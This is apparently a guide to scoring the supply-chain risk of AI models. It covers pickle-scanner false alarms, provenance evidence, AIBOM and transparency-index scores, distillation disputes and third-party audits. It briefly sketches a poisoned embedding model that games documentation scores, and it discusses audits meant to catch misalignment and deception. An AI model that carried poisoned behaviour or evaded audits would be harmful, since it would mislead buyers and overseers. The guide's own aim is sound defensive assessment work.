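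Qin and colleagues found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 popular pickle files. Only 21 had the label "unsafe", and the researchers inspected those and found them all benign. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. They use a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, which is normal when rebuilding a model but could also be part of an attack. A scanner that checks only the function's name will flag both uses.

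Qin and colleagues also judged Ultralytics' YOLO11 benign. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, YOLO11 had the most derivatives of any flagged model, 100 of the 419. About a quarter of the apparent spread through fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that is probably harmless.

False alarms outnumber real finds partly because malicious models are rare. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before it was detected. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed 23 malicious models among 77,974. Both rates are about one in 3,500, although each study counts only the malicious models its own tool caught.

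At that rate, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. When Ali and Case tested Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, on 252 harmless models, it wrongly flagged 16, or 6.3%. Among 100,000 models, about 29 would be malicious, and a scanner with the same error rate would flag about 6,300 harmless ones. Even if it caught all 29, only about one warning in 220 would be correct. The real proportion depends on the mix of files, since many formats give a scanner little to flag.

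A scanner's measured error rate also depends on which files count as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues used nearly the same test files but relabelled 21 "malicious" ones as harmless, mostly because they did nothing worse than print a message. ModelScan's false-alarm rate then rose from 6.3% to 12.7%. Before using a published error rate, a rater should check whether flagging a harmless demonstration of an attack was counted as a correct detection or a false alarm.

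Scanners also miss real threats. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, ModelScan detected 29%, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 56%. Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof". *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners, so a model on another hub may have no warning because nobody scanned it.

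A scanner warning should probably trigger a review before anyone loads the file. Deducting a fixed number of points for each warning would mostly penalise harmless models, but ignoring warnings could let an attacker take over a server. The retailer can often avoid the review by loading a safetensors copy instead. Otherwise, it should have someone inspect the file and record the scanner, its version, the date and the result.

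### A popular model with a warning

Apart from test models, the flagged model that developers mention most is *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. Protect AI warns that its PyTorch file runs code when loaded. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 mentions of the model in 449 repositories, along with 24 fine-tuned derivatives and 82 Spaces. They report more than 655,000 downloads, probably for a single month, because its Hugging Face listing in December 2024 showed 1,887,647 downloads for the previous month.

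The warning may be a false alarm. The listing includes a log of an ordinary training script saving the weights, and it also offers a safetensors copy. But the log doesn't prove that the PyTorch file is still the one the script saved.

Under Endor Labs' criteria, the model's downloads and Spaces raise its score. If the warning is correct, the same numbers also indicate how many people the model could harm. An identical file under another name, used by only four repositories, would be just as dangerous to a buyer who loaded it but would score lower. Malicious code in the popular copy could reach over a hundred times as many projects.

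A model's popularity is some evidence that it is safe, though weak, because one of its many users would probably have noticed crude malware. But the download count covers every version published under the model's name. If the owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, uploads a new file, it will appear beside a total that comes from downloads of earlier versions.

A rater should therefore record popularity as exposure and use it to decide which models to review first. The retailer's own risk depends more on what the assistant can access than on how many other people use the same model. If the embedding model runs in a sandbox with no network connection and no customer records, a malicious file can do much less damage, however popular the model is.

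## Scoring gaps in the provenance of data and models

The retailer needs provenance records to find out what data its embedding model was trained on, because a clean scan and a valid signature don't show this. Suppliers' records are usually incomplete, so a rater has to decide how far to trust what is recorded and how to score what is missing.

### Absent, stated, documented or verified

The information in a completed field can range from a guess to a proven fact, so the rater should grade the evidence behind each field before counting it. The table shows four levels of evidence for the source of Larkfield's training data.

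| Level | What the retailer would have | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing, or placeholder text | Anything |
| Stated | "Public web text and customer-service chats" | The statement may be false or leave out a source |
| Documented | Named sources with collection dates, licences and cleaning steps | The list may not match the data Larkfield used |
| Cryptographically verified | A signed record that ties the hash of each dataset to the hash of the finished weights | The data may still be poisoned, unlawful or private |

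Larkfield would move from "stated" to "documented" by giving details that others can check. For example, if it listed the sites it crawled and when it crawled them, an outsider could read those sites' terms of use and search archived copies for planted text.

A verified record has to be made during training. The training software hashes each dataset as it loads it, records the code and settings, and hashes the final weights. It then signs the whole record so that nobody can edit it unnoticed. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that work roughly this way. AIBoMGen signs an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) as part of the training run, while Laminator and AICert use special hardware to produce the proof, so that a buyer doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims.

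Signing a field doesn't raise it to this level, because a signed "public web text" is still only a statement. A dataset hash helps only someone who can obtain the dataset and recompute the hash. The record also covers only one training run. Larkfield fine-tuned its model from "roberta-base", so even a perfect record of the fine-tuning would leave the parent model's data at the level its developer had reached.

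### What each gap leaves open

Poisoned data is the main security concern. As with a compromised base model, the retailer can check whether a known case of poisoning reached its own model only if Larkfield has listed its sources and dates. Otherwise it has to test the model's behaviour, and its tests may miss the question that reveals the poisoning. Even a complete record can't rule out poisoning that nobody has discovered yet.

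Unlawful data is mostly a risk to the developer, but a buyer may have to replace a model that its developer withdraws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much 13 developers disclose, reports that Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Of the 13 developers, only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

Private data raises different questions, such as whether the people in Larkfield's customer-service chats agreed to this use and whether anyone removed their names. A language model may repeat such details to strangers. Deleting a chat from a database also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others omitted whether and how a deletion request affects the training data.

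Test contamination happens when a model's training data includes the questions used to evaluate it. The model may then do well from memory. An embedding model that leads a public ranking for this reason could retrieve the wrong help page when a customer asks something new. None of the 13 developers disclosed how much their training and test data overlapped, so a rater who gives credit for published test results is relying on scores that outsiders can't fully interpret.

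An undisclosed parent model can pass on any of these problems, as well as a backdoor or a licence that forbids commercial use. Seven of the 13 developers disclosed which models their flagship derived from.

Good evidence on one of these points can't make up for a gap in another. For example, a valid licence for the customer-service chats doesn't make it less likely that someone planted false text on the web pages.

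### Distillation and disputed parents

Developers can also derive one model from another without copying weights. In distillation, they send a stronger model many prompts and train their own model on the replies. The new model's files need not resemble the stronger model's, so comparing hashes won't reveal the link.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models (training their own models on the outputs) on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's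 awareness. They say the companies hid the traffic behind resellers and proxies, in breach of the American developers' terms of use. They also say that DeepSeek used the replies to train its R1 and V3 models, and that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if the US uses the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

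The two governments agree on more than their language suggests, since NSA, CISA and FBI also call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique". They disagree about whether these companies obtained the replies improperly, and a buyer can't determine this by inspecting the models. The ministry doesn't speak for the developers, so a rater should ask each developer what it used.

The case also shows that a point for disclosure doesn't guarantee that the disclosure is complete. One indicator in the 2025 index is whether the developer discloses the models its flagship derives from, including any it distilled. Seven companies earned that point. Only seven scored anything in that indicator's group, and they included DeepSeek, for R1, and Alibaba, for Qwen 3, so both must have earned it. If the American allegations are true, their disclosures were incomplete, but the index gives credit for an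 adequate disclosure and can't establish whether anything is missing from it.

The dispute also affects buyers whose models descend from Qwen. The rater should mark the lineage as disputed, record the accuser, the reply and the dates of the accusation and reply, and count the field as neither satisfactory nor bad. The buyer's risk is mainly legal and commercial. For example, a customer or government may refuse products built on the model. The allegation is not evidence of malicious code or poisoned data.

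### What the OWASP generator's score counts

Most raters who want to score documentation will come across the AIBOM Generator from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance. The user enters a model's name, and the tool collects what it can from the model's page, writes an AIBOM and gives a completeness score out of 100. Erfan and colleagues ran this tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), its makers launched it in 2025 and later gave it to OWASP so that a wider community could develop it.

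*Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (Li, 2025) gives the weights of the score's five categories as 20, 20, 20, 30 and 10, and Erfan and colleagues confirm them.

| Category | Weight | Examples of fields | Average share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | Format and serial number of the AIBOM itself | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | Purpose, supplier, compliance with standards | 40% |
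| Component basics | 20 | Model's name, version, description, licence | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | Datasets, limitations, safety assessment | 20% |
| External references | 10 | Links to the website, source code, paper | 68% |

In each category, the tool divides the number of fields present by the total number and multiplies the result by the category's weight. It adds the five results and applies penalties, which depend on whether a missing field is critical, important or supplementary. Two or three missing critical fields lower the total score by 10%, and four or more lower it by 20%. Five or more missing important fields lower it by 5%, on top of any other penalty.

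Some of these priorities are odd for a measure of provenance. The file of field definitions that Li quotes classifies the label identifying the AIBOM's own format as critical, and an explanation of how the model reaches its outputs as supplementary. The file also lists four points for the label and one for the explanation, but the formula that Erfan and colleagues used counts all fields in a category equally. Anyone who recalculates a score should say which rule they followed.

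The tool writes the required fields, so every model starts with 20 points for having an AIBOM. Other fields are nearly as automatic. A model with the lowest score observed in every category would get 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5, or 49.1 points. A 5% penalty lowers this to 46.6, the lowest score in the sample. The highest was 68.7 and the mean was 54.3. A score of 50 is therefore close to the bottom of the observed range, and a buyer who reads it as "half documented" will be misled.

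Some filled fields contain nothing the supplier wrote. Li explains that the tool can infer values such as the model's purpose, and uses fallback values to keep the AIBOM's structure intact when it finds no data. This may be why almost every AIBOM had a description but hardly any had a meaningful one.

The tool can also miss information that is there. In *ALOHA*, which describes another AIBOM generator, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) counted section headings in the 10,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 1,118 had the standard heading "Training Data", but many owners use their own headings, such as "training", which appeared 491 times. Software that looks for the standard headings will give those owners less credit than they deserve.

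Comparing scores over time is also risky. Li lists one field for external references, but Erfan and colleagues report four. With four, each link is worth 2.5 points instead of 10, so the same model page could get a different score from each version of the tool. OWASP has said it is working on the completeness scoring, so raters should record the version number with the score.

OWASP says on the tool's page that the score evaluates how well a model is documented, which is mostly fair. Elsewhere, OWASP promises a score for "quality and coverage", but the formula measures only coverage.

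An attacker could score very well under this scoring method. Suppose someone poisons an embedding model so that it retrieves a false returns policy, and uploads it with a well-written model card. The card names a respectable dataset, includes a permissive licence, lists a few harmless limitations and links to a real paper about a different model. Each of these fills a field, so the score could reach the top of the observed range. Larkfield's model would score lower because Larkfield has withheld its sources, even if its data are sound.

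The models that scored highest in practice have a milder version of the same problem. Of the 97,940 models, 269 tied for first place, and most of those were repackaged versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Their uploaders had probably copied much of the documentation from the original developers. This documentation may describe the original model accurately, but it does not show what an uploader did to the weights afterwards.

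### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what large developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scores each company based on one flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the third edition, published in December 2025, as the current one. That edition covers models that were flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all of which their developers have since replaced.

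The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are "upstream" and concern what went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Twenty of the upstream indicators cover data, and the rest cover computing power, training methods, cost and staff. Of the data indicators, 12 cover how the developer acquired the data, three cover how it processed them, and five cover properties such as size and mix of languages.

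The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports on the 100 indicators, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and discussed the others until they reached a consensus. Each company then had a week to reply to its draft score, and many then exchanged emails or met with the researchers.

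| Company | Score | Who wrote the report | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | Company | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | Company | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | 2 | 1 |
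| Meta | 31 | Company | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | 0 | 0 |

The mean score is about 41. A buyer who cares about provenance should look at the data columns first, because the total also includes points for things like a published whistleblower policy. For example, Writer ranks above AI21 Labs overall, but AI21 Labs disclosed considerably more about how it acquired its data.

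Developers that release a model's weights may not release its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models but scored only about 30 on average. This pattern seems to have continued into 2026. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

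The mean transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that transparency then declined in 2025. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years, including Mistral, which lost 37 points, and Meta, which lost 29.

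But the means before and after the 17-point drop aren't directly comparable. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. They also made some indicators harder to meet. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies changed as well, and fewer of them wrote their own reports.

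The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. A company can publish new facts in its report that no outsider could have found, such as an organisation chart, and companies that decline to write one may be more secretive in general. To separate the two, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a change log. On those, the averages were 4.6 and 3.5, a much smaller gap in proportion. The effort of writing a report therefore probably explains a large part of the difference, though six indicators and 13 companies are too few to show exactly how much.

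The reply stage had a similar effect. Companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points, although no company had changed how it trained its models. This is a success for an index of disclosure, because the information is now public, but it would be a serious flaw in an index of risk.

### Five unknowns out of ten fields

Suppose the retailer is considering a rival to Larkfield's model and checks ten equally weighted provenance fields. Four are satisfactory, five are unknown, and one is bad because the developer admits that it never removed personal details from its data. The rival's score depends largely on how the rater scores the five unknown fields.

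| Treatment of unknowns | Score | When it is defensible | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | 40 | The supplier could easily answer, and the buyer needs the answer | Filling every field, if only with vague text |
| Leave out | 80 | The gaps have nothing to do with the answers | Hiding bad answers |
| Give half credit | 65 | Past checks found about half of such unknowns satisfactory | Hiding bad answers, but less strongly |
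| Report a range | 40 to 90 | The rater has no basis for a guess | Disclosing good answers to raise the lower end |

Four of the five known fields are satisfactory, so leaving out the unknown fields gives a score of 80. This amounts to assuming that 80% of the unknown fields are satisfactory too. That would be reasonable if a software fault had erased five fields at random, but it is too generous when the supplier chooses which fields to fill in.

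If the supplier deletes its admission about personal details, the bad field becomes a sixth unknown. The score then rises from 80 to 100 if the rater leaves unknowns out, and from 65 to 70 if unknowns get half credit. If unknowns count as zero, the score stays at 40, so the supplier gains nothing by hiding the problem but also gets no credit for disclosing it. The range widens to 40 to 100, so a buyer can at least see that the rater now knows less.

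Counting unknowns as zero is right for a completeness score, because an empty field is incomplete. As a risk score, however, a 40 could describe either a supplier with six known problems or one with six unanswered questions, and the retailer might reject the first but ask the second for the missing answers.

Raters need evidence to give a gap half credit, as they would for any other amount. If a rater has followed up 50 similar gaps and found 35 of them satisfactory, the credit should be 0.7, which gives this supplier a score of 75.

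The range requires the fewest assumptions. Its lower end treats all five unknowns as bad, and its upper end treats them all as satisfactory. A range this wide can be enough for a decision, although buyers often complain that it is useless. If the retailer's pass mark is 35, the model passes whatever the answers are. If the pass mark is 60, the model needs two more satisfactory answers, so the retailer can stop asking as soon as two answers are satisfactory or four are bad.

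Changing how unknowns are scored does not fix a bad choice of fields. If the one field that scored badly had been a licence forbidding commercial use, the retailer should have rejected the model regardless of its total score.

Before scoring a gap, the rater should also check whether the developer is responsible for it. A field may be unknown only because nobody searched well enough, or because the question doesn't apply. For the six companies that wrote no report, the transparency index's AI agent found relevant public information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for eight. The index makes some allowance for gaps that aren't the developer's fault. A developer that lacks a figure, such as its energy use, still earns the point if it explains this and names the cloud provider that has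 the figure.

### Whether silence is a warning sign

There is a reasonable argument for treating a developer's silence about its data as evidence of risk. A developer with clean, licensed data can win customers by showing its records. Developers with slightly worse data then have a reason to show theirs, so that buyers don't assume their data is among the worst. If this continues, only developers with something to hide stay silent. But this reasoning holds only if disclosure costs little, developers know where their data came from, and buyers care.

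Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say as little as possible about the sources of their training data. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that details of its training data could help attackers poison the data, and that details of its computing power and architecture could reveal trade secrets. If Google is right about poisoning, withholding those details might make its model slightly safer.

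How much a rater can learn from silence depends on how many sound suppliers are also silent. Suppose that 10% of suppliers have a serious problem in their data and that 90% of those stay silent. If 70% of the sound suppliers are silent too, then out of 1,000 suppliers, 720 are silent and 90 of those have a problem. A silent supplier therefore has a 12.5% chance of having a problem, compared with 10% for suppliers overall. If only 20% of sound suppliers were silent, the chance would be 33%.

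These figures are invented, but large developers look much more like the first case. Eight of the 13 in the index earned no points for the properties of their data, and it is hard to believe that all eight have a serious problem and the other five don't. Some omissions are also plainly harmless. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and didn't name one in 2025, which doesn't suggest that its model had become more dangerous.

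Confidentiality doesn't excuse every gap. IBM faces the same copyright law as its competitors, yet it earned all 34 upstream points. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues think business customers have more use for the information, which suggests that much of the nondisclosure persists because paying customers haven't objected to it.

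Google's security argument also has limits. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. They evidently found a level of detail that informs customers without helping thieves, and they could probably disclose at least some facts about their data in the same way.

A rater should therefore consider which particular harms a developer's silence is evidence of. If a developer fighting copyright claims won't name its data sources, that is some reason to worry about unlawful data but hardly any to suspect poisoning. Silence deserves more attention when disclosure would do the developer no harm. Larkfield has no obvious commercial reason to hide which "roberta-base" it used, so if it still hasn't answered after two requests, it may not know.

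Provenance gaps are common on Hugging Face and tend to occur together. In the sample of Erfan and colleagues, only 2.9% of the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper documented any technical limitations, compared with 37% of models with all three. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, but careless record-keeping is still a risk, because the owner won't be able to tell whether a newly discovered problem affects the model. One owner's carelessness may also cause several gaps, so a rater who deducts points for each may count the same fault several times.

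The retailer can test a claim of confidentiality by offering to accept an independent reviewer's report on the records instead of the records. A developer concerned only about trade secrets has little reason to refuse. One that is being sued might still refuse, for fear that the reviewer's notes would end up in court. An unexplained refusal is better evidence of a problem than the developer's original silence, because the offer has removed the most common innocent explanation.

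## Scoring third-party audit evidence

An outside reviewer can sometimes read records that a supplier won't show its customers, so an audit can provide evidence that disclosure scores don't capture. But "independently audited" may mean that an accountant tested a year of login records, or that a researcher spent ten days running tests on a model. The rater has to find out what the auditor did before giving credit for the audit.

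### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Criteria | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier statement | Whatever the supplier chooses | The supplier | Usually its own policy | The supplier's choice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification body | The ISO/IEC 42001 standard | Three years, with yearly checks |
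| SOC 2 report | Controls around a named service | An accounting firm | Criteria from the US accountants' institute | One date (Type 1), or usually 3 to 12 months (Type 2) |
| Model evaluation | One model's behaviour on chosen tests | A specialist evaluator | The evaluator's tests | Days to weeks |
| Company-wide audit | Models, computing hardware and decision-making | A team of specialists | The company's claims and policies, the law and industry practice | Months to years |

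Supplier statements vary greatly in quality. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about why misalignment in its models (a tendency to pursue goals their developers didn't intend) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page document raised the company's own rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed earlier. Because the company had a reason to leave this admission out, a rater can believe it more readily than the reassurances, which still need an outside check.

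To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and correct the problems it finds. The certification body reads the company's documents, interviews staff and samples records. The company, not the certification body, decides how much risk is acceptable, so two certified companies can treat the same hazard very differently. The scope printed on the certificate also needs checking, because it might cover a developer's customer-support team but not the team that trains its models.

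A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls, such as how it limits who can log in to a service and how staff approve changes to the code. Only the security criteria are compulsory, and the supplier can choose to add others, such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout the audit period and lists the tests that failed. SOC 2 has no pass mark, so a "SOC 2 compliant" logo is much weaker evidence than the report. The report may leave out the supplier's cloud provider, and it usually assumes that customers have controls of their own, such as keeping their API keys secret. Neither the accountant nor the certification body would normally test a model for a hidden backdoor.

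A model evaluation tests the model itself, but often for only one purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release. METR (2026) used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds or assess the model's alignment. It would therefore be wrong to record this evaluation as "passed an independent safety audit", because METR didn't conduct one.

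Some of the evidence in a third-party evaluation may come from the supplier. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests itself.

Company-wide audits are the newest kind. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for them because an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. The developer may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, or the auditor may examine the best-behaved of a dozen models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. In its June progress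 report, METR (2026) called periodic company assessments much more promising for such risks than checking one model at release.

A favourable audit of an AI company as a whole doesn't show that the model version behind a retailer's assistant is sound, especially if the retailer uses an older, cheaper version that the auditors barely examined.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. A level describes how much confidence the audit can support, not how well the company performed, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

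| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | API access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Part of the models' internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | All models' weights, training data, all relevant staff and safety communications | Full access, plus short-notice inspections of buildings |
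| Methods | The auditor's own tests, limited attempts to break safeguards, a few interviews | Rerunning some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps | Negligence, cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
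| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; abilities that are hard to draw out | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

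The authors call their cost estimates loose and highly uncertain. The dates for the top two levels also depend on significant investment beginning soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if more companies bought audits.

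The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements and would typically conclude something like "three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks." At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, the auditor makes few of those assumptions, but someone very suspicious of the company still wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for uses like verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

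Brundage and colleagues considered some earlier assessments to be at AAL-1. Since their paper, no auditor appears to have published a report with an AAL label, although confidential ones may exist. METR's ten-day evaluations are probably closest to AAL-1. Its newer arrangement with Anthropic is harder to place. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. That is at least as much access as AAL-2 calls for. But AAL-2 also requires certain tests and rules on independence, so a rater should record what METR did and not assign a level that METR hasn't claimed.

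The levels don't help much with the retailer's embedding model. Larkfield isn't a frontier developer, and even an AAL-1 audit might cost more than the retailer's whole assistant. The retailer could instead pay a specialist to spend two days comparing Larkfield's data records with its public description.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of suppliers are unsound, meaning that they have a serious fault an audit is supposed to find. A lenient audit passes 95% of sound suppliers and 60% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 suppliers, 760 of the 800 sound ones pass, and so do 120 of the 200 unsound ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a supplier is unsound from 20% to 13.6% (120 of 880), which is a small reduction for an audit that may have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

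A stricter audit that passes only 20% of unsound suppliers would let 40 through. A pass would then leave a 5% chance (40 out of 800). In general, if *u* is the share of suppliers that are unsound, *a* the share of sound suppliers that pass and *b* the share of unsound suppliers that pass, then

chance of being unsound after a pass = *ub* / (*ub* + (1 − *u*)*a*).

These rates are illustrative, and real ones are rarely known. To measure *b*, someone would have to re-examine suppliers that had passed, using a better method than the original auditor's, and few people have a reason to pay for that. Still, the example shows why it's more useful for a rater to ask how often a bad supplier would have passed the audit than to ask whether this supplier passed, which is what most raters ask.

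The chance that a supplier is unsound after passing an audit also depends on which suppliers apply. If only 5% of applicants were unsound, one that passed the lenient audit would have a 3.2% chance of being unsound, which is lower than the 5% after the strict audit in the first example. The chance is lower only because the suppliers were better to begin with, so an audit's score should reflect just the change it makes to the estimate.

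A failed audit can be more informative than a passed one. The lenient audit fails 80 unsound suppliers and 40 sound ones, so a supplier that fails has a 67% chance of being unsound, up from 20% before the audit. A scoring sheet with a box for "audited" but no place for bad results omits this information.

### Why certificates don't add up

A developer might have a SOC 2 report and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security. Many questionnaires give points for each. But all three assessments may be based on the same access logs, incident register and explanations from the same manager, and one firm may have done all three.

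Suppose each of the three is as lenient as the first audit above. If their errors were independent, three passes would reduce the chance of unsoundness from 20% to 13.6%, then 9.1%, then 5.9%. If they all relied on the same evidence and missed the same faults, the second and third passes would leave the chance at 13.6%. A rater who adds up certificates assumes independence, which is the most favourable case, but the truth is usually somewhere between the two.

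To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the rater can list the claims each assessor checked, the records they used and the dates those records covered. Where two assessors used the same records to check the same claim, the rater credits only the stronger check. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might earn credit for showing how the developer assesses AI risks, but not for password controls that the SOC 2 auditor had already tested. The same method applies when a reseller presents its cloud provider's certificate alongside its own.

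### Awarding credit and letting it expire

The rater should credit specific claims rather than the supplier as a whole. The rater therefore starts by writing down what the buyer needs to know, such as "only authorised staff can change the hosted model's weights", and then grades the audit on four features.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No outside check | Reviewer read documents or tested the model from outside | Reviewer tested a sample of records or controls directly | Reviewer had continuous access and chose what to examine |
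| Scope | Another product, or unclear | The company, but perhaps not this product | This product, with some parts left out | This version and every part the claim concerns |
| Independence | Supplier's own staff | Supplier could edit or redact the conclusions | Supplier paid or granted access, but couldn't alter the conclusions | Someone else paid and chose the reviewer |
| Age | A material change since, or over two years old | One to two years | Six to twelve months | Under six months |

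An audit's credit is the lowest of its four grades. Adding or averaging the grades would let a deep audit of the wrong product earn credit, and it would treat ordinal levels as quantities. Taking the lowest grade relies only on the order of the levels, but it assumes that a 1 for scope, for example, limits an audit about as seriously as a 1 for independence. That is a judgement, so the rater should publish the table and apply it to every supplier.

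The finding goes in a separate field as favourable, favourable with exceptions, inconclusive or adverse. The credit shows how much weight to give the finding. An adverse finding with a credit of 2 counts against the supplier as strongly as a favourable finding with the same credit counts in its favour, and an inconclusive finding counts neither for nor against the supplier.

Suppose the developer of the retailer's hosted model provides a Type 2 SOC 2 report for a period that ended four months ago. The accountant tested who could change the model but left out the cloud provider. The developer paid for the work but couldn't alter the opinion. The grades are 2 for depth, 2 for scope, 2 for independence and 3 for age, so the credit is 2. The accountant also found that three of 25 departing employees had kept their access for more than a week, so the finding is "favourable with exceptions", and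 the retailer should ask whether the developer has fixed the problem. The same report scores 0 for scope on the claim "the model has no backdoor", so it receives no credit for that claim.

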